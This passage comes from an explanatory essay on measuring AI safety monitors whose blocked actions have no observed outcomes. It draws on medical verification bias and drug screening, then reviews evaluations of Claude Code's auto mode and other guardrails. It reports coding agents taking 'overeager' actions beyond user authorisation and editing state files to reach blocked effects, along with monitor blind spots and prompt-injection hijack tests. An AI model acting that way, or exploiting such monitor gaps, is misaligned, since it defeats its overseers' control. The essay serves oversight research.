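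A team could instead release only actions that it can undo, such as deleting a branch that has a backup. This limits the damage if the team judges correctly what it can undo. It can't unsend an email, and someone may copy a leaked password before the team changes it. The measured recall also applies only to reversible harm. Suppose 120 of the 200 harmful actions are reversible and the monitor blocks 110 of them, but it blocks only 40 of the 80 irreversible ones. The experiment would give a recall of 92%, while the monitor's overall recall is 75% and its recall on irreversible actions is 50%.

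The case is strongest for running blocked actions in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real system. The team can run all 300 instead of a random 30, including those with the highest scores, so positivity holds for every harm that the sandbox can reproduce. The sandbox has to include whatever determines the outcome. For the agent that tried to delete the wrong cluster job, that means the record of who owned each job. A sandbox can't easily show what a stranger would do with a leaked password or how a customer would react to a false message. The agent might also notice that it is in a sandbox and then behave differently.

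These gaps make blocked actions look safer than they are. If the sandbox reproduced only 100 of the 150 harms that the monitor blocked, the team would estimate recall at 67% instead of 75%. Underrating the monitor is fairly harmless in itself, but retraining on the results would be worse, because the next monitor would learn from 50 harmful actions labelled safe. Most of these would probably be actions whose harm depends on the outside world. A team can reduce this risk by recording "no harm in the sandbox" separately from "harmless", and by having people review the actions whose effects would extend beyond the sandbox.

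For some decisions, no form of release is acceptable and no sandbox exists. If doctors withdraw life support from a patient in a coma because they expect no recovery, nobody can learn whether that patient would have woken up. Weighting is also hard to justify, because doctors base the decision on the same prognosis that the model is supposed to improve. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) fills the gap in the data with experts' judgements of what would have happened to such patients, but no later outcome can show whether those judgements were right.

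## Evidence from medicine and drug testing

Most medical tests pose an easier problem than the withdrawal of life support, because doctors could find out whether a patient who tests negative is ill. They seldom do, since the definitive check is often a biopsy or another risky, expensive procedure. Similarly, a team that reviews only the actions its monitor flags could check the others but doesn't. Medical statisticians have worked on this problem of unchecked negatives since at least the 1980s.

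### Tests whose negatives go unchecked

Verification bias is common in published research. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 112 studies in major medical journals found it in 54% of them, and another review found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) use a hypothetical screening programme to explain the problem. In it, 500 people are scanned for cancer. Doctors urge everyone with an abnormal scan to have a biopsy, and a few people with normal scans also have one.

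| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Doctors call recall "sensitivity". Specificity is the share of healthy people the test clears. If we count only the people who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers (91% sensitivity) and cleared 35 of 60 healthy people (58% specificity).

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It assumes that the unchecked people in each row have cancer as often as the checked ones. Two thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, so about 67 of the 100 people in that row have it. One in eight of the biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, which implies 50 cases among the 400. In general,

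sensitivity = n₁a / (n₁a + n₂b)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of positive and negative results, and a and b are the shares of checked people in each group who have the disease. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%, and the corrected specificity is 91%. The scan had seemed good at finding cancer and poor at clearing healthy people, when the opposite was true.

The correction fails if doctors choose whom to check for reasons that the test result doesn't capture. Suppose people check 100 actions the monitor passed because somebody complained about them, and 20 turn out to be harmful. The correction would apply that 20% to all 9,700 passed actions and estimate 1,940 misses, when there are only 50. Choosing the actions at random removes this problem.

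*Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a paper on a needle test for breast cancer, treats every patient without a tissue examination as unverified, even if doctors followed that patient up. Similarly, an action that the monitor passed and nobody has complained about is unverified, so a team shouldn't record it as harmless.

### A random audit of passed actions

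When reviewers in the running example open only the 300 flagged actions, recall appears to be 100%. If they also open a random 970 of the 9,700 passed actions, they should find about 5 harmful ones, which implies about 50 among all 9,700. The formula then gives a recall of 150/200, or 75%. Unlike releasing blocked actions, this review does no extra harm, because the passed actions have already run.

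The estimate is still rough. If the audit finds five misses, the 95% confidence interval for the total number of misses runs from about 16 to 117, so recall could be anywhere from 56% to 90%. The audit also has about a one in nine chance of finding two misses or fewer, which would lead the team to estimate recall at 88% or more. It has about a one in eight chance of finding eight or more, which would put the estimate at 65% or less.

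Cronin and Vickers show that a single patient can change the corrected sensitivity substantially. In their cancer example, it is 77% if the 40 biopsies after a normal scan find two cancers, 87% if they find one, and 100% if they find none.

In 2004, Dannecker and co-authors tested self-collected swabs for the virus that causes cervical cancer. Only 122 of the 435 participants had the definitive examination, which found no disease that the swabs had missed. The estimated sensitivity was therefore 100%, both before and after correcting for the unexamined participants, because scaling up zero misses still gives zero. Cronin and Vickers calculate that one missed case would have cut the corrected figure to 70%.

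A much larger 2002 study of heart scans by Miller and co-authors gave a steadier result. Of 14,273 patients, 1,853 had the definitive test, which found 32 cases that the scan had missed. The corrected sensitivity was 65%, and it would have been 68% with 25 missed cases or 62% with 40. The precision of the correction depends mainly on how many missed cases the definitive test finds, and much less on how many patients are in the study.

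An audit takes many reviews when harms are rare. Reviewers have to open 194 passed actions to find one harmful one, compared with two flagged actions. The relative error in the estimated number of misses is roughly one divided by the square root of the number found, so an error of 10% requires finding about 100 misses. That would take about 19,400 reviews, but the monitor in the example passes only half that many actions.

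A better monitor is even harder to measure. If it missed only 5 harmful actions in 9,700, an audit of 970 would have a 59% chance of finding none of them. The team could then be 95% confident that the monitor had missed no more than about 30 harmful actions and that its recall was at least 83%, but they couldn't tell whether it had missed 5 or 25.

A team can find more misses by opening the passed actions with the highest scores. In the earlier table of scores, 44 of the 50 misses are among the 700 passed actions that scored above 0.1. The team could open all 700 and use its other 270 reviews on a random sample of the 9,000 that scored lower. It would most likely find 44 misses in the first group and none in the second, and estimate recall at 77%, very close to the truth. But finding no misses in 270 reviews doesn't rule out another 120 or so among the 9,000, so recall could be as low as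 47%, which is a weaker guarantee than the plain random audit gives.

In a simulation with 5,000 patients, Cronin and Vickers found that checking more people can make the corrected estimates less reliable. The test's true AUC was 0.75. When 10% of patients had the definitive check, spread fairly evenly over high and low results, 95% of the corrected estimates fell between 0.68 and 0.82. When 60% had the check but almost nobody with a low result did, the range was 0.55 to 0.82.

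Reviewers' mistakes also matter more when harm is rare. If they wrongly label 1% of harmless actions as harmful, the audit of 970 will count about 10 harmless actions as misses along with the 5 real ones, and the estimated recall will fall to about 50%. A second reviewer can easily recheck those 15 actions. Finding the harms the first reviewer overlooked is much harder, because they could be anywhere in the other 955.

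### When a warning works

An accurate medical warning can look like a false alarm once doctors act on it, because the hospital's records then show a patient with dangerous signs and a good outcome. A model retrained on such records will underestimate the risk.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* (2019), conclude that the more effective a model and the treatments are, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They warn that refitting the model may not be the best response, and recommend modelling the treatments along with the outcome.

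Suppose the monitor in the running example only warned users and blocked nothing. It would flag the same 300 actions, 150 of them harmful. If users changed their commands after 100 of the 150 accurate warnings, 50 flagged actions would still do harm. A team that judged the monitor by outcomes would calculate its precision as 17% instead of 50%, and its recall as 50% instead of 75%. If users heeded every accurate warning, both figures would be zero, and the team might switch off a monitor that was preventing 150 harms.

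Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used records from about 130,000 intensive-care patients to simulate the effect of retraining a model. For one simulation, they divided records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center into ten periods. They trained a model to predict deaths in one period, then simulated its use in the next. They changed some of the deaths it correctly predicted to survivals, as if doctors had heeded the warnings and saved those patients. They then retrained the model on the altered records and reset its threshold to catch 90% of recorded deaths.

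When doctors saved 5% of the correctly flagged patients, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after one retraining in one period, but it varied a lot between periods. Averaged over all the rounds, it fell from 0.60 to 0.48, or to 0.41 if doctors saved half of those patients. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the journal version of the study reported a loss of 9% to 39% of specificity after one retraining.

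These losses are surprisingly large for so few changed records. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die and the model flags 90 of them. Saving 5% of those 90 changes four or five records. Vaid and colleagues left the changed records in the test data, so each saved patient whom the new model flagged counted as a false alarm. But four or five extra false alarms among 900 survivors would lower specificity by only about half a percentage point.

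A second assumption may explain part of the rest. The simulation also had staff neglect 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as low-risk, and recorded those patients as dying. If some deaths occur among people who look healthy, the threshold has to fall to catch 90% of deaths, which causes many more false alarms. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining damages the model even with little or no neglect, so the neglect assumption is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

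Neither of two remedies fully restored performance. One was to tell the model which patients had received treatment because of an earlier prediction. The other was to drop those patients from the training data. Most of them had been in real danger, so dropping them leaves too few dangerous cases. The same thing happens when developers train a monitor only on passed actions.

One model can also distort the training data for another. In a second simulation, with records from hospitals in New York, the hospitals first used a model that predicted kidney injury and then built a new one to predict death. When doctors prevented the injury in half of the correctly flagged cases, 185 of the 404 deaths linked to kidney injury were missing from the new model's training data because those patients survived. The new model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63. A company with several monitors could have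 the same problem. If one monitor stops agents from searching for passwords, the team building another to detect data leaks will see fewer of the leaks that stolen passwords make possible.

Real deployments give less clear evidence. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) mentions a model that the US Veterans Health Administration used nationally, whose false alarms increased over time. Either successful treatment or an ordinary change in the patients could have caused the increase. The paper also cites a long-running study of kidney-injury prediction in which updating could improve the model, so retraining isn't always harmful.

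A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of a patient who has severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model puts the patient's chance of survival at 9%. The hospital doesn't offer a machine that oxygenates the blood to anyone whose predicted chance is below 10%, so the patient dies without it. The next model is trained on data that includes that death, and it predicts even lower chances of survival. Retraining can therefore raise or lower a model's survival estimates, depending on whether people respond to a bad prediction by helping the patient or by giving up.

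Liley and colleagues, who showed that repeatedly updated scores can end up predicting their own effect, also consider adding a new score while keeping the old one. Doctors act on the old score first and then on the new one. The new score estimates the risk that remains after doctors have acted on the old one, which is the right risk to estimate as long as the old score stays in use.

Passed actions are therefore suitable training data for a second filter that runs behind the first monitor. If the rival monitor in the earlier example replaced the current one, recall would fall from 75% to 45%. As a second filter, it would catch 30 of the 50 harmful actions that the current monitor passes and raise recall to 90%. But a second filter can only block more actions, so the first monitor's 150 false alarms would remain. Liley and colleagues also show that if doctors keep adding scores, later scores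 can behave chaotically under some kinds of response.

### Patients outside the model's influence

Developers can learn what would happen if nobody used a risk score by withholding it from a hold-out set of patients, and they can train the next version on that group. Adding a score doesn't provide this information. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) shows how to choose the size of the group, using a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, as an example. A larger group makes the next score more accurate for everyone else but leaves more patients without one.

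A simple calculation shows how the best size depends on the population. Let N be the number of patients and n the number held out. Suppose a score trained on 100 patients is no better than having no score, and the harm from its errors is proportional to 1/n. If we count the harm to one patient from having no score as 1, the total harm is

n + (N − n) × 100/n

which is smallest when n = 10√N. A health service with a million patients would hold out 10,000 of them, or 1%. A hospital with 10,000 patients would have to hold out 1,000, or 10%.

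Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) set out the ethical objection to hold-out sets in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. Doctors have a duty to use helpful information, and held-out patients lose that help for the benefit of other people. In a clinical trial, researchers can usually say that nobody yet knows which treatment is better, but they can't say that about a score that is in use because it works. Hospitals also couldn't easily ask for consent, because volunteers differ from other patients and a score trained on them would be less accurate for everyone else.

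Supporters of holding out patients reply that the alternatives also harm patients. A score that nobody updates goes out of date, and one updated on patients it has already helped may underestimate the risk for the people who need help most. Doctors still assess held-out patients, who can still have every treatment. Chislett and colleagues conclude that each option violates some ethical principle, so hospitals have to compare the risks in each case. Holding out whole hospitals or regions would at least give patients in the same place the same care, though care would differ between places.

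They compare two real models. SPARRA estimates the risk that a patient in Scotland will need emergency hospital admission within a year. They think a hold-out group is defensible for SPARRA because family doctors consider its score along with much other information, and any harm from withholding it would probably be small and slow. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of a life-threatening reaction to infection. They consider it a gross violation of research ethics to withhold those alerts, even with consent.

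A monitor that blocks destructive commands is more like the sepsis alert, because the damage can be immediate and permanent. It is a worse candidate for a hold-out in one respect, because an agent without a monitor may have nobody watching it, while a patient without a score still has a doctor. The case for a hold-out is stronger when a monitor only warns about problems that people can fix later. Developers could have the monitor score a random share of sessions without showing its warnings, then compare those scores with outcomes that the warnings hadn't changed.

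### Drugs that nobody tested

Pharmaceutical companies predict whether a new compound will be toxic using safety models trained on compounds that chemists chose to make and test. Chemists drop other candidates early, for instance because the body might turn them into reactive substances, so they never learn whether those compounds would have hurt anyone. Generative AI now proposes molecules similar to the ones chemists used to avoid. Dunn and Beltran (2026), in *Beyond survivorship bias*, ask how much a company should rely on its safety model when that happens.

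They define risk as the model's average error, and compare the risk measured on tested compounds with the risk in the model's intended use. The gap has three parts:

intended-use risk − observed risk = context term + proposal term + selection term

The context term covers changes in the effects of the same compound, for example because patients take a higher dose. The proposal term arises because the new generator suggests a different mix of compounds. The selection term is the difference between all the compounds chemists used to propose and those for which the company has results.

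The same split works for a monitor. Suppose a new monitor is wrong about 1% of the actions the old monitor passed and half of those it blocked. A new agent then raises the share of previously blocked kinds of action from 3% to 9%. Finally, the company gives the agent access to production systems, where the new monitor's error rate on the other 91% of actions doubles to 2%.

| Actions | Error rate | Increase | Term |
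|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent, passed actions only | 1.0% | | |
| Old agent, all proposed actions | 2.5% | 1.5 points | Selection |
| New agent | 5.4% | 2.9 points | Proposal |
| New agent with production access | 6.3% | 0.9 points | Context |

A test on the old log would give only the 1.0%. To find the rest, the team would need to know how the new monitor does on actions that the old one blocked. Dunn and Beltran also point out that the context and proposal terms depend on the order of the changes. If the company granted production access before it changed the agent, the context term would be about 1.0 points and the proposal term slightly smaller, but the selection term would stay the same.

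The equation is an accounting identity, so it is always true but doesn't determine how large any of its terms is. If a safety rule kept every compound of some kind out of testing, positivity fails, and reweighting the tested compounds can't recover the missing results. The company then needs to gather new evidence about such compounds or limit what the model is allowed to decide.

The surviving records can also exaggerate how much a new generator has changed the mix. In Dunn and Beltran's invented example, a risky type of compound made up 8% of the old proposals and 1% of the compounds that reached full testing. It makes up 15% of the new generator's proposals. The real increase is less than twofold, but it looks fifteenfold to anyone who compares the new proposals with the tested compounds. Monitor developers can avoid this error more easily than chemists can if they log every proposed action,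 including the blocked ones.

Dropping an old safety rule also removes whatever protection it gave. Suppose a company retires a hand-written rule against forced overwrites of a repository because its learned monitor does well in tests. If the rule stopped every forced overwrite, the monitor's training data contain no outcomes for them, and with the rule gone, nothing else stops them. Dunn and Beltran treat the missing evidence and the missing protection as separate problems. New tests could show whether the monitor's predictions were right, which a new safeguard wouldn't do, but the company would still be unprotected against forced overwrites.

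Old rules for screening drugs may not have been correct. Chemists treat a drug's tendency to block the hERG potassium channel in the heart as a warning sign of dangerous heart rhythms. Verapamil blocks that channel but carries a low risk. It also blocks a calcium channel, which a test of the potassium channel alone wouldn't show. A company that rejected every drug that blocks the potassium channel would lose some safe ones and never find out.

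Companies can sometimes test rejected compounds without giving them to patients. Dunn and Beltran describe a 2025 study by Shinozawa and co-authors, who ran two laboratory tests on 51 compounds that a company had dropped for liver toxicity. At least one test found a problem with 38, and 13 passed both. The study didn't establish which of the 51 would injure people's livers, so the tests may have missed dangerous compounds among the 13. Running blocked commands in a sandbox can likewise miss harmful ones.

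Dunn and Beltran present a framework without testing it or reporting new data. They propose an experiment to compare two sets of decision rules. Both would use the same safety model, candidate compounds and testing budget, but only one would also use the records of why chemists rejected earlier compounds. They say companies should narrow or drop the extra requirements if a precise estimate shows that those records don't improve decisions.

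## Monitors of language models and AI agents

Companies that run AI monitors have published much less about the loop than lenders and hospitals have. The published work measures parts of the loop, such as how often a monitor misses known harmful actions, but apparently nobody has yet followed a deployed monitor through several rounds of retraining on the actions it passed. Researchers can therefore only infer whether a deployed monitor's errors grow from one version to the next.

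Auto mode, the monitor for Claude Code, has the most published evidence. Its classifier is a general-purpose language model with a long set of fixed instructions. Anthropic describes improving it by rewriting those instructions and changing what the model reads, and doesn't mention training it on its own past decisions. If those decisions do affect later versions, they probably do so through the test cases developers use to choose between versions.

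### Nine misses in 52

In Anthropic's first published test, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real tool calls by employees, or about 40 false alarms. Anthropic doesn't explain how it decided which calls were harmless, but this matters little. If it treated all 10,000 as harmless, some of the 40 may have been blocked correctly, in which case the true false-positive rate would be slightly lower.

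Reviewers could have audited the actions that auto mode let through among the same 10,000 calls, but Anthropic reports only the false alarms. The 17% miss rate, with a sampling range of about 9% to 30%, comes from the 52 real actions described earlier. Anthropic calls these actions "overeager" because the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

Each of the 52 actions entered the set because it was refused or flagged. This selection can't affect the false-positive rate, which comes from other data. It also differs from the usual verification bias, because the classifier's own verdicts apparently didn't determine which actions were examined more closely. That bias could still arise if software resembling the classifier raised some of the later flags, and Anthropic doesn't specify where those flags came from.

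The selection can bias the miss rate in either direction. If people notice mainly blatant actions, which the classifier also catches easily, the measured miss rate would be too low. But an employee may refuse a command because of information missing from the classifier's input, such as who owns the branch the command would delete. A set full of such cases would overstate how often the classifier misses ordinary harm.

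The classifier's quick first stage missed 6.6% of the 52 actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic used this test set to adjust the first stage and to decide what the classifier should read, so the classifier would probably do somewhat worse on new actions of the same kind.

Even exact error rates wouldn't show how much harm gets through, because that also depends on how many calls are harmful. If one call in 100 is harmful, auto mode lets about 17 harmful actions run in every 10,000 calls, and about two thirds of its blocks are correct. If one call in 1,000 is harmful, fewer than two harmful actions run in every 10,000 calls, but only about one block in six is correct. Nobody can tell from 52 collected cases which rate of harmful calls is closer to the truth.

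### What people notice

The August 2026 study with paid testers gives some idea of how much human attention can distort a miss rate. The planted command was only text in a permission prompt, so it never ran, even if the tester approved it. Auto mode judged the same commands, and Anthropic published enough figures to fill in the whole table.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
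| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode missed 6 of the 143 commands that testers refused, or 4%, compared with 11% of all 1,053 commands. If Anthropic had built a test set from only the commands that people noticed and refused, much as it collected some of the 52, it would have understated the miss rate by more than half.

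Anthropic doesn't draw this comparison. If the vendor used only a few different commands, a single command that was easy for both people and auto mode could explain the whole effect. Still, given this result, I think 17% is more likely too low than too high.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, plausibly because of fatigue, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, which also weakens the comparison between people and auto mode. People might do better if their own database were at risk, but they would have to improve a lot to reach auto mode's 89%.

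### Sessions already flagged

The rates of serious unrequested harm, 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, come only from flagged sessions. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a 10-point scale, where 7 is comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

The comparison could reverse if the safety pipeline flags auto-mode sessions more often than manual ones, perhaps because auto mode lets the agent work for longer. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, it would find 63 seriously harmful sessions per 100,000 with manual approval and 72 per 100,000 with auto mode. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates.

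The pipeline could also share auto mode's blind spots. Suppose 100 sessions in each mode would cause serious harm unless blocked, and manual-mode users approve every action. The pipeline can detect 80 of these harms, and auto mode, which relies on a similar model, blocks the same 80. The other 20 go ahead undetected in both modes. Auto mode is safer in this example, but the pipeline would find 80 harmful manual sessions and no harmful auto-mode sessions, when the true numbers are 100 and 20.

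People also choose their mode, and those who approve actions by hand may do different work from those who use auto mode. I read the 6.3% and 2.4% as moderate evidence that auto mode prevents some serious harm, but they don't measure the rate of harm in either mode.

### AmPermBench

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine operations work such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each request makes the user's aim clear but leaves the exact targets or the level of risk uncertain. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the benchmark allowed (95% confidence interval about 74% to 87%).

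Part of the explanation is that many of the actions never reached the classifier. File edits inside the project skip it, and they made up 37% of the 253 actions that changed something. When the expected command wasn't available, agents often achieved the same effect by editing a file that stored the system's state. Of the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70% of the harmful ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

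Ji and colleagues don't see a contradiction with Anthropic's 17% and attribute the difference to a different workload. How each team found its harmful cases also matters. Anthropic's test set contains actions that somebody objected to, while AmPermBench counts every action outside its answer key as harmful, whether or not anyone would have noticed it.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later ran the benchmark on newer versions of three coding agents. Claude Code's monitor missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, the one in OpenAI's Codex missed 78 of 84, and the one in Qwen Code missed 28 of 35. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that put the action out of scope appeared in neither the user's request nor any earlier tool output, so the miss counts depend heavily on the benchmark's answer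 key.

In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. According to the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence with the missing rules and resubmitted the same actions, the three monitors missed between 8% and 26%. They also raised fewer false alarms, and Claude Code's rate fell from 42% to 2%.

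Most of the original miss rate therefore measures whether a monitor can guess a rule that nobody stated. People do leave such rules out, so the danger is real, but Anthropic's 17% measures something different. The 13 misses in 24 also don't show that auto mode improved after April, because the sampling range is about 35% to 72% and the two studies used different versions and labels. According to Yang and colleagues, a language model supplied the labels in the April study, while theirs came from an executable answer key.

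| Source of the harmful actions | Missed by auto mode |
|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after Anthropic strengthened the classifier | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands planted in testers' sessions | 11% |
| Real actions that employees refused or that drew a later flag | 17% |
| AmPermBench in November 2026 | 54% |
| AmPermBench in April 2026, actions the classifier saw | 70% |
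| AmPermBench in April 2026, all actions | 81% |

Several versions of auto mode are mixed together here, so the order isn't exact. But the miss rate is lowest when the command itself looks dangerous and highest when the harm depends on what the user meant.

### Block rates are not error rates

The block rate is the easiest number to collect from a live monitor. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, have included a block since mid-May, and calls this evidence that auto mode is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But false alarms alone could produce the same figure. If auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, a session with 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one block.

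*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks what customers ask Uber's AI agents and what the agents reply, but not the steps in between. Uber's engineers track block rates and use sudden changes to decide what to investigate, but they require examples with known labels or a separate review to estimate errors.

Uber also runs each new set of rules in shadow mode, where the rules are applied to live traffic without blocking anything, so the team can see where the new and current rules lead to different decisions. Pal and colleagues warn against treating agreement with the current rules as proof of correctness. Shadow mode also can't supply the missing outcomes of blocked requests, because the current rules still decide which requests reach the agent. Pal and colleagues report that the monitor wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate interactions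 in production and allows fewer than 2% of those it should stop.

### Judges that read the log

When no outcome is available, a person or a stronger model can label the logged proposal. At Uber, a judge model reads each sampled interaction without seeing the monitor's decision, which keeps it from just copying it. Reviewers then decide the cases where the judge and the monitor disagree and a sample of those where they agree.

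The sample of agreements matters because it may contain mistakes that both models made. In the running example, suppose a judge reads all 9,700 passed actions and recognises 30 of the 50 harmful ones. Reviewers who checked only the disagreements would calculate a recall of 150 out of 180, or 83%, when the true figure is 75%. Both models passed the other 20 harmful actions, and a random 10% of the agreements would contain about two of them.

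*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a Microsoft study, tested how well a second model, the judge, can recognise a guardrail's errors when people aren't allowed to read the traffic. The study used three guardrails and 13 labelled data sets. Each judge learned from 12 data sets and then assessed the guardrail's verdicts on the thirteenth. The guardrails were right 58% to 69% of the time, and the best judge for each one correctly assessed 79% to 84% of its verdicts.

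That is a useful gain, but the strongest type of judge still missed roughly a quarter to two fifths of the guardrails' errors. Several judges shared some of the same failures. The judges that gave probabilities were also badly calibrated on unfamiliar data, and even the best was off by about 21 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues conclude that such judges can help rank decisions for further review but can't reliably estimate a guardrail's overall accuracy.

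A judge can also share the monitor's blind spot because it reads the same input. Auto mode's classifier reads commands but not most of their results, so it may see a command to cancel a numbered job without seeing who owns that job. Yang and colleagues tested ten model settings on such commands. The models missed 60% of wrongful cancellations when they were given the ownership rules but not the tool outputs, and 4% when they were given both. Without the rules, extra information didn't reduce the overall miss rate. A judge therefore needs both the facts that the monitor lacked and a clear definition of harm.

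Even a well-informed judge's labels are predictions, which still need some real outcomes to correct them, as in the estimators discussed earlier.

### Simulating the steps after a block

A judge who labels one command doesn't learn what the agent would have done next. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, try to generate the rest of a task from logs alone. They train a model to produce what the agent would see after each action, such as the next web page. The agent and the model alternate until the task ends, and another part of the model predicts how well the agent did.

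Propensity weighting would be unworkable here because the weights would span roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The simulated tasks were much better at ranking agents. Across six comparisons, the average rank correlation with real performance was 0.82, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

The ranking task was fairly easy because most comparisons involved five versions of one agent, which acted at random 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. With only five versions to rank, the uncertainty was large, and in one comparison the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1. Liu and colleagues measured only the ranking and didn't test whether the predicted scores were right in absolute terms. A safety team would need accurate absolute scores to estimate how many blocked steps would have led to harm.

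The tasks included answering questions and shopping online, and no monitor had filtered the logs. A simulator for a monitored agent would have to learn from the sessions the monitor let continue. If the monitor always stops searches for passwords, the simulator has no examples of what happens after such a search, and it may generate what looks like ordinary work. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't cover agents whose behaviour is entirely absent from the log.

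Teams can sometimes run the blocked step and undo it. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the test system rolls back any command that the monitor under test rejects and gives the agent the reason. This can reveal a command's immediate effects without a learned simulator. But the agent then continues from the restored state, so nobody sees what it would have done if the command had not been rolled back.

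### Planted tests

Planted tests don't need a judge or a simulator, but they measure the monitor only if the harmful action reaches it. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude through instructions hidden in web pages and other material. None succeeded with auto mode on. According to Anthropic, only 0.09% succeeded on average against its latest models with no monitor. The agents resisted nearly all the attacks themselves, so the monitor had almost nothing to catch.

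The 720 attempts also came from 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If runs of the same scenario tend to have the same result, the evidence is closer to 72 independent tests, and the true success rate for attacks of this kind could be as high as about 4%. Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a disaster involving coding agents, wants more independent confirmation.

An agent that refuses to cooperate can leave gaps in a test. *Ajar* (2026), which compares several defences for agents, put each test action in the agent's background instructions so that the agent would propose it. Claude never proposed one variant, so auto mode has no score for it. Putting the instruction in the user's message didn't work either. Auto mode then allowed every action, presumably because it treated the message as permission.

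Yang and colleagues had a similar problem when they reran whole tasks with the missing rules included. No agent proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs, so the monitors' miss rate is undefined.

Planted cases also cover only the harms that testers think of. In the study with 1,053 testers, the dangerous command replaced an ordinary prompt, so the user had probably said nothing that resembled permission for it. But in most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, a remark that resembled permission misled the classifier. The planted commands may therefore leave out the most common cause of real misses, which would help explain why auto mode did better on the planted commands.

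### Separate estimates for passed and blocked items

A safety classifier can wrongly pass a harmful item or wrongly block a harmless one, and its verdict determines which error is possible. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Thiago Sandoval and Ufuk Topcu therefore estimate the two kinds of error separately. They add two small models, one for passed items and one for blocked items, to a safety classifier that screens conversations with a chatbot. Each model uses the classifier's internal state to estimate the chance that the verdict is wrong. If that chance is more than half, the system reverses the verdict.

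Separate models did better than a single shared one in all 60 comparisons. Across three classifiers and two data sets, the system caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier alone had passed. A language model assigned the labels by applying a written policy. Measured against human labels, average accuracy improved in four of the six combinations of classifier and data set.

The estimates can also be used to detect a change in the traffic. If the classifier misses a new kind of harm, the block rate may stay the same, but the estimated error among passed items should rise. Sandoval and Topcu simulated ten attack campaigns, each based on a type of harm they had left out of the small models' training. They ran each campaign ten times, gradually raising that harm's share of traffic from zero to 30%.

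The system detected all ten campaigns in every run. By the median alarm, the new type already made up 11.5% of the traffic, and about 420 such items had arrived. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without a campaign. A standard method that tracks the classifier's scores also detected every campaign, slightly later but with no false alarms.

After an alarm, somebody has to label fresh items so that the team can retrain the small models and test the result. A repair counted as successful if performance afterward was within five percentage points of its earlier level. With a limit of 1,500 labels per episode, repairs succeeded in 79 of 100 episodes, and the median number of labels used was 600. Only 44 of the 79 successful repairs increased recall on the test items, and the median change in recall was 1.4 points, so many of the repairs had little effect. When the available data was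 the only limit on labels, 87 repairs succeeded.

Part of the original problem returns because nobody labels anything until an alarm sounds. Sandoval and Topcu also ran campaigns one after another, and after each repair they counted the new harm as part of normal traffic. In two of the five sequences, the last campaign didn't set off the alarm, so no audit followed and there were no labels to show whether it did any damage. An ongoing random audit, with or without an alarm, would cover this gap.

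All of this drift was simulated, one type of harm at a time. The method also requires access to the classifier's internal state, which a company that rents its monitor usually won't have.

### Learning from user reports

Some developers would prefer to let users find the errors. *LiSA*, the method introduced earlier for adapting a guardrail after release, turns reported mistakes into written rules. A general rule can influence later decisions only after enough evidence supports it. If s reports support the rule and c contradict it, its confidence is a low quantile of the distribution

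Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

If no report has contradicted a rule, its confidence at the 5% quantile is 0.22 with one supporting report and 0.87 with 20. The system also writes narrower rules when similar cases have different right answers.

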